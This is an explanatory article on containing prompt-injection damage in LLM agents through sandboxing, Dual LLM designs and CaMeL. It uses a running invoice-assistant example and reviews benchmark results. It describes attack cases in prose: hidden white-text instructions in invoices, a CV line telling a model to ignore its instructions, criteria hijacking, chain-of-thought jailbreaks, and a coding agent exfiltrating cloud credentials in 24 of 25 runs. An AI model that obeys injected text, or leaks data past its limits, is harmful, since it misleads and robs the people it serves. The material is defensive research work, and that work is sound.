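# Sandboxing a model's reasoning steps and tool calls to limit the damage of hijacked reasoning

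## Hijacked reasoning and what a sandbox can do about it

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a computer process can read, change or contact, whatever the process tries to do. Web browsers run code from unfamiliar sites in a sandbox so that a malicious page cannot reach the files on the machine. Engineers now apply the same idea to systems built around large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these systems can now read mail, browse the web, run code and move money. An attacker who can get such a system to read their text can sometimes take control of it.

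The subject has no settled name, and work on it appears under the terms privilege separation, isolation, containment and information-flow control. All of this work starts from the assumption that some attacks on the model will succeed, so the system around the model has to keep the damage small.

### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next one, adds it to the end and repeats. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought, in the same way before it gives an answer. Developers can also give the model tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for outside software to do something, such as search a mailbox. The software does it, the result goes at the end of the same sequence, and the model continues from there. A model that runs in this loop until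 it finishes a task is called an agent.

A small company might set up an assistant of this kind to handle its suppliers' invoices. The assistant reads each emailed invoice and checks it against the company's account with that supplier, which records the company's orders, their prices and the supplier's bank details. It pays the invoices that match and replies to the sender. It has separate tools to read the mailbox, look up supplier accounts, make payments, send email and run code. It uses code to open attachments and add up columns. By the time it decides whether to pay, its sequence holds the developer's instructions, the company's request, the email written by the supplier (who could be anybody), the supplier's account and its own reasoning so far.

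Developers use role tags to label each part of the model's token sequence as system instructions, user message, chain of thought, reply or tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes these tags as a ranking of authority. Under that ranking, system instructions take priority over the user's, the model should trust its own chain of thought, and it should treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

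Ye and colleagues measured whether the tags do this job. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The probes gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being chain of thought with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, which should have pushed the probability to zero. The result depended on the style of the passage and hardly at all on the tag. One gardening conversation is weak evidence by itself, but the same pattern appeared in other models, and the degree of confusion predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose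 from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

Engineers have solved the same problem in older technologies. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle instructions to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new signalling system ended this in the 1980s by giving control signals their own channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, and a careless program passes them on to be run. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command.

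David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why no such cure exists for language models. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation between them. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such built-in separation. Training it to favour instructions, or highlighting which text is data, only adds a distinction on top. David C concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. That caution seems right, since nobody has either built an architecture that fixes it or proved that one is impossible.

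### What an attacker can change

A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it act or judge as an attacker wishes. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) separates direct injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls outside material the model reads, such as a web page or email. The main risk to the invoice assistant is indirect injection. Injections also differ in what they change, which greatly affects what a sandbox can do.

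Hijacking can change a model's goal. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model then follows the hidden line instead of the recruiter's request.

An attacker can change the standards by which a model judges without changing its goal. Suppose a model sorts email, and one message states that only emails with active links now count as spam. The model still sorts spam, as the user asked, but lets through a scam that contains no link. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) give this example in *Reasoning Hijacking* and set three conditions for this type of attack: the task instruction stays the same, no injected text orders a particular answer, and the answer still changes. Their criteria attack often worked against defences that had suppressed most attacks on the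 goal.

Hijacked reasoning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, such as help with a fraud, which developers train it to turn down. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that very long stretches of harmless reasoning can weaken that training. In their pilot on one open model, the model complied with 27% of 100 harmful instructions when its reasoning was cut short and 80% when it was drawn out. Here the attacker is usually the user, who wants something the model would otherwise withhold.

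If the invoice assistant's goal has been changed, the change tends to be visible in a tool call that nobody asked for, such as a payment to a stranger. A changed standard is not visible in this way, because the assistant makes only the kinds of tool calls the company meant to allow. For example, if an invoice includes a note that totals within 15% of the order now count as a match, the assistant looks up the right account, compares the right figures, finds a "match" and pays the right supplier too much.

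### Chance times damage

The case for containment rests on a short piece of arithmetic:

expected harm = (chance of a hijack) × (damage the hijack does)

Expected harm is at most p × B, where p is the chance of a hijack and B is the blast radius, the most damage that a compromised part of the system could do. Training the model, warning it about suspicious text and filtering its inputs all aim to reduce p, while isolation aims to reduce B.

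Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) splits the risk of deploying an agent in the same way and gives some idea of how low p can go. On a benchmark of prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. To use invented dollar figures, suppose the invoice assistant can pay from a bank account holding $200,000 and a persistent attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding. The expected loss is up to $10,000 per persistent attacker. If the payment tool has a hard ceiling of $2,000, the expected loss falls to at most $100, even though the model is just as easy to fool. The company can set the ceiling itself in ordinary software, but it can only estimate p against attackers who keep trying and adapting.

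The value of p can also be close to one. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent followed those instructions in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment work in such a case, which means blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials where the agent cannot read them.

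Neither factor stays fixed while an engineer works on the other. Anthropic counts it as a benefit of a tight sandbox that people can relax their oversight, but with less oversight a hijack may run longer before anyone notices. Access grows as well. The company says that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. B also cannot fall to zero in a useful system, since an assistant that pays invoices must be able to make payments.

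### Older ideas about untrusted programs

Lampson (1973) described a closely related problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He asked how a customer who gives data to a service program written by somebody else can stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could leak the data through obvious routes such as files and messages, but also through the bill. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so a dishonest program can encode the customer's secrets in it. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

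Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He thought this quite impractical, so he relaxed the rule: a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined.

The bill example has a close counterpart in a language-model system where one component reads invoices. To be useful, that component must return something to the rest of the system. If it can return only an amount and a supplier number, an attacker who controls it has only a few bits to influence the other components, but if it can return a paragraph of prose, the attacker can include new instructions.

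Confinement is meant to stop a service from leaking information. Lampson also considered services that don't perform as advertised, but he set that problem aside and saw no general technical solution to it short of certifying the program. He noted that the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. An assistant that approves a padded invoice has failed to perform as advertised, and a sandbox will not improve its judgement.

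Two years after Lampson's note, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of least privilege: every program and user should hold only the privileges the job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or error. David C describes a modern version that came from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A company would not let an unknown supplier operate its payment system, so a model that has just read an unknown supplier's email should not be able to operate it either. The rule is attractively simple, but it forbids most of what the invoice assistant is for, and much of the engineering in this field goes into recovering some of that usefulness.

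Privilege separation applies least privilege within a single program. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied it to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. A login service needs full rights over the machine for a few operations, but it spends much of its time parsing data from strangers on the network. They split the service into a privileged monitor process, which performs those few operations, and an unprivileged process, which handles the network data. Before login, the unprivileged process runs in an empty directory under its own account, according to the OpenSSH notes in DragonFly BSD, a Unix-like operating system. A bug in that process no longer gives an attacker control of the machine. The split blocked vulnerabilities in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that were unknown when it was made and that filters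 for known attacks would therefore have missed.

### Where the walls can go

OpenSSH's developers could split their program because its code was separable. A system built on a language model can be divided at the interfaces between the model and everything else. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research up to June 2026 and sorts it by five such boundaries.

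| Boundary | What crosses it | An intact wall in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | Requests from the person who sets the task | A clerk can ask for a payment but cannot rewrite the developer's rules |
| Agent–tool | Tool descriptions, arguments and results | The account lookup returns figures, and the assistant takes no orders from them |
| Agent–execution | Decisions on their way to becoming actions | Ordinary software checks each payment before any money leaves |
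| Agent–agent | Messages and shared notes between agents | A bookkeeping agent treats the assistant's summary as a claim to verify |
| System–environment | Emails, documents, web pages, stored memory | The text of an invoice remains something observed and never becomes a command |

Jing and colleagues give each interface a contract that sets how much trust, authority, capability and lasting state may pass through it. Crossing a boundary is harmless in itself and becomes a violation only when something exceeds the contract. They classify each attack by the earliest boundary it violates and treat later violations as propagation. A poisoned web page that leads to a stolen password therefore counts as a system–environment violation, even if the theft happens many steps later. They admit that this classification takes some judgement because many attacks touch several boundaries. They also find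 that benchmarks are fairly mature for attacks through the user and through outside content, but much less so for execution controls, messages between agents and recovery after an attacker has corrupted stored data.

None of the five walls runs through the chain of thought. Once the text of an invoice is in the sequence, only a tag separates it from the model's reasoning, and the probe results show that the tag has little effect. Ye and colleagues also tested this from the attacker's side. Models tended to accept outside text as their own conclusions when it sounded like their own reasoning, even when the argument was absurd. When the researchers reworded the same arguments without the mannerisms of model reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. No monitor can be placed between one thought and the next within a single run of the model. A designer can instead divide the work among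 several runs and put walls between those, for instance by keeping the model that chooses the tool calls (the planner) away from untrusted text and having a quarantined model with no tools read it.

### One poisoned invoice

Suppose the company has built none of this. One model has all five tools, its calls run unchecked, and it keeps notes from one day to the next. An invoice arrives with a few extra lines in the attachment, in white type on a white background. When the assistant opens the attachment, the lines enter its input sequence, and this time it follows them.

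The obvious loss is money, because the payment tool accepts any bank details and any amount up to the account balance. The assistant can also search the mailbox for contracts or passwords and put what it finds in a polite reply to the sender. Chhabra and colleagues describe a similar case outside the laboratory. EchoLeak, a flaw that came to light in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in mid-2025, meant that an email with engineered text could make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. The code tool exposes anything else the machine can reach, such as stored credentials for other services.

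Some of the damage lasts beyond the day of the attack. If the assistant writes in its notes that this supplier has new bank details, it will read the note the next day as its own record and pay the attacker again without another injection. If it sends its summary to a bookkeeping agent that trusts its messages, the false details spread to a second system. The logs may be of little help afterwards because, as Anthropic points out, when poisoned text has steered an agent into sending data out, the record shows only a successful and authorised request.

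In Jing and colleagues' terms, the attack began at the system–environment boundary and then crossed at least three others. A restriction at any of them would have prevented some of the damage. A payment tool that accepts only bank details already on file stops the theft. An email tool that cannot attach or quote other messages protects most of the mailbox. If the code tool also has no outside network access, and the assistant cannot write lasting notes after reading a stranger's email, these limits together prevent nearly all the harms on the list. An invoice from a real supplier, with the correct account number, could still mislead the assistant into accepting a total that is 15% too high.

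### Keeping score

Researchers judge these defences by attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. Neither means much alone, since an assistant that refuses to open email would have an attack success rate of zero against emailed attacks but would fail every task that requires reading email.

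Many published results in both come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and an online bank. The agent has 74 tools across the four. There are 97 user tasks, each a request that a person might make, and 27 injection tasks, each an attacker's goal. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which gives

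(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases

for workspace, Slack, travel and bank in that order. The bank setting comes very near to the invoice assistant. One of its user tasks asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and one of its injection tasks is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

In each case the injected text sits where outsiders' text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that it is embedded in realistic content, not just appended to a tool's output. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got any money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

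The benchmark measures utility with no attack, utility under attack, and targeted attack success rate, which counts only cases where the attacker's specific goal is achieved. Comparing these figures between papers takes some care because the benchmark has grown and papers count successful attacks differently. *SecOPD* (2026) gives 949 pairs for version 1.2.1, and the whole increase is in the workspace setting, which went from 240 to 560. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses 130 pairs, tries seven attack templates on each, and counts a pair as a successful attack if any template works, so its rates will run higher than those of a paper that tries only one.

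Under the strict check, a hijacked agent that sends the money to the wrong account by mistake scores as safe, because the attack has failed. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's inability to carry out the attack rather than resistance to hijacking. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often could not complete the attacker's task even after falling for it.

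AgentDojo's tasks are also short, averaging only three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark. An assistant working through a month of invoices would take hundreds. Every injection task also orders the assistant to take some action, so even a perfect AgentDojo score is no evidence that the assistant would resist a supplier who only wants it to apply a more generous definition of a match.

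## Separating the planner from the model that reads untrusted text

The first and largest separation in a system like the invoice assistant is between the planner, which chooses the tool calls, and the quarantined model, which reads text written by outsiders.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) connected the two models through ordinary software that he called the controller. The controller runs the tools, stores the results in variables, and shows the planner only the variables' names.

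Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner writes a tool call to fetch the email, and the controller runs it and saves the email as `$VAR1`. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the email, sends the request to the quarantined model and saves the answer as `$VAR2`. It tells the planner only that the summary is ready. Finally, the planner tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user. If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting anything, and the planner never sees the order.

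Willison assumes the quarantined model could be hijacked at any moment, so its free text must never reach the planner. He makes one exception, for answers that the controller can check. For example, if the quarantined model has to sort an email into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can confirm that the answer exactly matches one of them before passing it on. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but can't use it to send the planner instructions, because the answer can only be a category name.

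Some later systems use Willison's name for the design but don't follow his rule. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the planner reads a summary written by the quarantined model. The quarantined model's prompt tells it to copy only plain facts, such as filenames and numbers. This may filter out many crude injections, but it gives no guarantee, because the design assumes the attacker can control the quarantined model. A hijacked model may ignore its prompt, and the planner would then read text that the attacker helped to write.

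Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text through to the planner removes the protection. The planner also trusts all user input, so a malicious prompt that a user pastes in reaches it directly, as happened in Anthropic's exercise with the stolen cloud credentials. A poisoned summary could also persuade the user to copy a block of scrambled private data into an attacker's website.

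### The right step with the wrong address

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a more basic flaw in this approach. Willison (2025) quotes its example and accepts the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner decides to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model reads the notes to extract these details. If an attacker has planted text there that makes it return the attacker's address, the controller sends the document to that address, even though every step in the plan is one the user asked for.

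Private data can also leak in a message sent to the right person. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers an email and also holds some private notes. The quarantined model normally writes a reply that depends only on the email, but an injection makes it quote the notes, and the plan sends the reply as usual.

The difference between control flow and data flow explains these cases. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines control flow as which function calls run, in what order and under what conditions, and data flow as the values that go into those calls and conditions. The Dual LLM pattern protects control flow, because only the planner chooses the calls, but leaves data flow unprotected, because the quarantined model supplies the values and nothing checks where they go.

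### CaMeL: a program in place of a conversation

Debenedetti and his colleagues built CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to close this gap. It keeps Willison's two models and has the planner write the whole job in advance as a program. The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or documents. It writes in a restricted version of Python, which the team picked because language models already write Python well.

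Suppose a clerk asks the invoice assistant to take the next invoice, pay it if it matches the order, and tell the sender the result. The planner might write this:

```python
email = get_next_invoice_email()

# An injection can change all three values in "invoice".
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Give the supplier number, order number and total in: {email}",
    output_schema=Invoice,
)

# Through them, it can change which record comes back.
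account = look_up_supplier(invoice.supplier_number)
order = account.orders[invoice.order_number]

# It can change which branch runs, but cannot edit or add a line.
if invoice.total == order.total:
    make_payment(to=account.bank_details, amount=order.total)
    send_email(to=email.sender, body="We have paid your invoice.")
else:
    send_email(to=email.sender, body="Your invoice does not match our order.")
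```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It calls the quarantined model like any other function, passing in the email and an `output_schema` that sets the form of the answer, here two reference numbers and a sum of money. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the planner never reads.

Each value carries a provenance tag, which the CaMeL paper calls a capability. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the tag as a record of the value's sources and permitted readers. The interpreter sets the tags, so a hijacked model cannot relabel its own output as trustworthy. The interpreter also tracks which values the program derived from which others. In the example, the quarantined model found the total in the email, so the interpreter treats the total as untrusted too.

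Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which Nikolaou and colleagues describe as a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In Willison's account of a similar program, the email policy allows messages to known, trusted recipients, and the system can ask the user to approve a message to an unknown recipient.

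The policies take more thought than the program does. The one for `make_payment` needs to be exact, for example allowing only bank details that the company's own supplier records returned, and amounts of up to $2,000. A policy that refused any argument with an email in its history would block every payment in this program, because the assistant found the bank details by using a supplier number from the email. The list of readers involves a similar choice. If only the company's staff may read the supplier accounts, a policy can stop a reply that quotes them, which closes the leak through the private notes, but it would also stop a legitimate reply telling a supplier that the order was for $400 and the invoice for $460.

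The CaMeL paper lists among its limitations that people must write and maintain policies, and that users may start approving everything if the system asks them too often. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system. A small company with an invoice assistant is unlikely to do better with its own policies without good defaults.

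The poisoned invoice from the previous section could contain hidden instructions for the quarantined model to search the mailbox, pay a stranger or write false bank details into the assistant's notes, but none of this happens because no line of the program does any of it. The hidden instructions can still change the three values that the quarantined model returns. A false supplier number brings up a different supplier's account, and a false total makes the test fail, so a genuine invoice goes unpaid. The most expensive outcome is probably a second payment for an order that the company has already paid for, since this program doesn't check for that. Even then, the program pays a real supplier the agreed price.

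The program also defeats the criteria attack with the 15% note, because the `==` operator compares the two numbers without a model. The planner happened to write the test this way, but CaMeL does not require it to.

### The results of 2025

With GPT-4o as the model, the CaMeL paper reported no successful attacks on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put its published figures next to their own run of GPT-4o without a defence:

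| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

Without an attack, CaMeL's utility was nearly 30 points lower than the undefended agent's. Under attack it was slightly higher, presumably because a hijacked agent often fails to finish the user's task. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. These figures need some caution because Bhagwatkar and colleagues quoted the published results after failing to fully reproduce them, and the 53.6% has a margin of nearly 10 points either way.

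In the same comparison, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a much simpler defence than CaMeL, in which a second model rewrites each tool result to remove anything that looks like an injection. It too had an attack success rate of zero, and it completed 74.1% of tasks. They took this as evidence that the benchmarks were too easy, and later work supports that reading. On these numbers alone, though, there would be little reason to write CaMeL's programs and policies.

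In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, with only the success rates of previous versions as feedback. A filter called PIGuard had stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, though it also lost the most utility on four of the five models. If CaMeL's policies are right, rewording an injection does not help an attacker, because the interpreter checks where a value came from, regardless of how persuasive the text was.

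### Newer runs

Later tests of CaMeL have mostly confirmed its security, but the share of ordinary tasks it completes varies widely between tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and kept the usual loop, in which the agent sees each tool result before choosing the next call.

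*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports the widest replication so far, using each of 15 open-weight models as both planner and quarantined model. Thirteen of the models had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Attackers succeeded in 20 of 13,935 attempts, compared with 2,322 when the same agents had no defence, and 17 of those 20 successes were against one very small model. The defence reduced average utility without an attack from 59.4% to 24.9% and increased token use per task from 28,000 to 93,700.

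Much of this loss came from programs that did not work. On eight of the models, CaMeL failed to produce a runnable program in more than 15% of cases, even after up to ten repair attempts. On Granite-4.2-8B, it failed in 68% of cases, so the absence of successful attacks on that model is little evidence of security. *ToolFence* (2026) traces CaMeL's slowness to the same process, in which the planner writes a long program and rewrites it after errors, and the quarantined model needs further calls.

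A planner also has to write code for data it has never seen. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and find the price, but CaMeL's planner has to know the layout beforehand. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of every tool's output before CaMeL could do reasonably well. Someone has to write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

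Stronger models seem to lose less utility when run with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems of several cooperating agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced utility by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a version of AgentDojo adapted to several agents, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successes occurred when one agent passed outside text to another as an instruction, which their extension, multi-CaMeL, is designed to prevent.

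However, they ran CaMeL without any policies, so the 13.4-point loss comes from protecting control flow alone. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A better planner can write better programs, but a policy that blocks a legitimate payment will still block it.

The benefit is also getting harder to see on these tests. GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show general immunity, because attackers who adapt have beaten every frontier model in large-scale tests. For a company using such a model, CaMeL's value comes from protecting against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

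### Four ways to divide the work

CaMeL is the most elaborate of a family of designs that share the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from this rule in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They advise building agents that can do less, and four of their six patterns separate planning from reading as this section has described.

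The **action selector** is the strictest design. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. For example, a customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Text in the order record can't hijack the model because the model never reads it. This also means the model can't answer questions about the order, compare two orders, or use one result to choose the next action.

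**Plan-then-execute** lets the model see tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants today's schedule sent to his boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss at a fixed address, with the body left blank. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the address, but it can control what goes in the body. The pattern cannot handle tasks where the number or kind of steps depends on what the agent finds, such as paying an invoice only if it matches or sending a reminder to each supplier who turns out to be late.

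Xu and colleagues' own system suggests that a fixed list of actions lowers utility. Before reading any tool result, its planner commits to every action that changes something, and ordinary software then applies strict rules to the arguments. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, but average utility was 28.1%, only slightly above CaMeL's. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the plan had left out an action that the task needed.

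In the **Dual LLM** pattern, the planner can choose each call after the previous one has finished, as long as it sees only variable names or answers from a checked list. This restriction rules out injected tool calls, and the planner can still carry out longer jobs by passing variables from one quarantined step to another. The pattern cannot handle tasks in which the planner must understand the content to choose the next action, such as replying sensibly to a complaint of a kind that nobody had listed.

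**Code-then-execute**, the pattern that CaMeL follows, replaces the list of calls with a program. The agent can repeat a step for every invoice in a folder or take different actions for different totals, and a person can inspect the program before it runs. An injection still cannot add a call. However, the planner must write code in advance for every situation that matters, and it cannot do this for a request such as "do everything on this web page", because the plan is on the page itself.

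For the invoice assistant, the choice comes down to this:

| Pattern | What a poisoned invoice can still change | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Nothing the model does | Read an invoice |
| Plan-then-execute | Any argument the plan left blank, such as the amount | Pay only when the totals match |
| Dual LLM | Values in the variables and answers on the checked list | Respond to anything the planner would have to read |
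| Code-then-execute | Values in the variables and the choice of branch | Deal with a case that the program left out |

A company can also combine these patterns, for example by using an action selector for the clerks' routine requests and keeping code-then-execute for the invoices. Another pattern, map-reduce, gives each document its own isolated model and belongs with techniques that isolate single reasoning steps.

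Planning everything in advance can work even when each step seems to depend on the result of the last. Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner wrote fallbacks in advance for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A CaMeL program averages 52 lines and 4.9 tool calls on AgentDojo. For computer use, it grew to 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

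With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, this approach kept up to 57% of the undefended agent's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five programs solved it. With one program per task, the figure was 28%. The token overhead was 1.88 times. Fides, a Dual LLM system that calls its planner again before every action, reached similar utility in tests on a smaller model, but its overhead was 29.6 times because the planner reprocessed the whole history at each step.

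### What an attacker can still steer

Every pattern that lets an agent use outside text leaves the attacker some influence. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that an agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan determined only by trusted information. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted values may decide which one runs. An attacker who pushes the invoice assistant into its `else` branch therefore hasn't violated control-flow integrity as they define it. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering.

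How serious this is depends on what the branches contain. The invoice program has two, and both are fairly harmless. The programs for computer use have about 40 each, many of which handle routine obstacles that an attacker can predict. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The planner's program contained a standard step to find and dismiss cookie notices, so the quarantined model returned the position of the fake one and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack for simple banner advertisements, but not for HTML5 banners, where the fake notice also appeared in the code.

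A policy is of little use here because a click might close a window, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on its position. A call to `make_payment` always moves money, and a policy can check the recipient and amount. The invoice assistant is therefore easier to protect than one that does the same job by clicking through the bank's website.

Information can also leak through the choice of branch. The assistant's two replies are fixed sentences and contain nothing from the supplier's account. But a rival who knows a supplier number and an order number could send invoices with guessed totals and learn from each reply whether the guess was right. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that tags that track data but not control flow are not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this channel by tagging control dependencies as well. In the invoice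 program, this would mark both replies as dependent on the confidential account, and a policy that keeps such information inside the company would then block them.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak, which comes from code that doesn't run. Suppose a variable `rich` starts as true, and a branch sets it to false if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the branch never runs, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret, and an email sent only when `rich` is true reveals that the balance is high. They also describe a leak in the loop that retries a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about the secret data, and enough retries could reveal all of it. An outsider cannot write the planner's program, so these are weaknesses in the guarantee more than ready-made attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists such side channels among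 CaMeL's main gaps, along with its trust in the user's initial prompt and the chance that an attacker will manipulate its output.

For the invoice assistant, judgement is a bigger problem than leaks. Real invoices include delivery charges, part shipments and rounding differences, so a test for exact equality would reject many honest ones. The company would soon want something more flexible, and the planner could provide it by changing the condition:

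```python
if query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Does this invoice match this order? {email} {order}",
    output_schema=bool,
):
    make_payment(to=account.bank_details, amount=invoice.total)
```

The quarantined model now decides what counts as a match while reading the supplier's note that anything within 15% is close enough. It returns a single bit in the required form. The program takes a branch that the planner wrote, the bank details come from the company's own records, and the amount is below the ceiling, so the policy allows the payment.

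## Isolating single reasoning steps and passing results between them

The revised condition fails because a single call makes the whole judgement with the supplier's note in its context. A designer can split the judgement into smaller calls. Each call starts with a clean context (a new token sequence that holds nothing from earlier calls), receives only the input its step needs, and returns a narrow result that software can check.

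For the invoice, the division might look like this:

1. One call reads the email and returns the supplier number, the order number, and a description, quantity and price for each line.
2. For each line, a fresh call sees only the supplier's description and the one in the order, and answers whether they name the same product.
3. Ordinary code compares the quantities and prices with the order, allows one extra line of up to $25 for delivery, and decides whether to pay.

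The note about 15% can now have little effect. It isn't part of a line's description, so it isn't passed to the second step, and the tolerance in the third step is a number in the code. The supplier could move the note into a description, but there it could only change the answer for that one line, and the code would still check the price. A hijacked first call can return false figures, but they gain the supplier very little as long as the code pays the price in the order and not the one on the invoice. Dividing the work this way won't catch a supplier who bills for the right part and ships a cheaper one, since no step includes inspecting the goods.

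### Map-reduce and context minimisation

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a general form of this design called map-reduce, after a method for processing large collections of data on many machines. A separate isolated model reads each document in the map stage, and another component combines the answers in the reduce stage.

In one example, an agent has to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email the information to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, instructions hidden in a malicious file can make it read other files and send their contents to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and returns only true or false, and a different model writes the email from the matching files. The attacker can then do no more than get the malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also have done by sending a real one.

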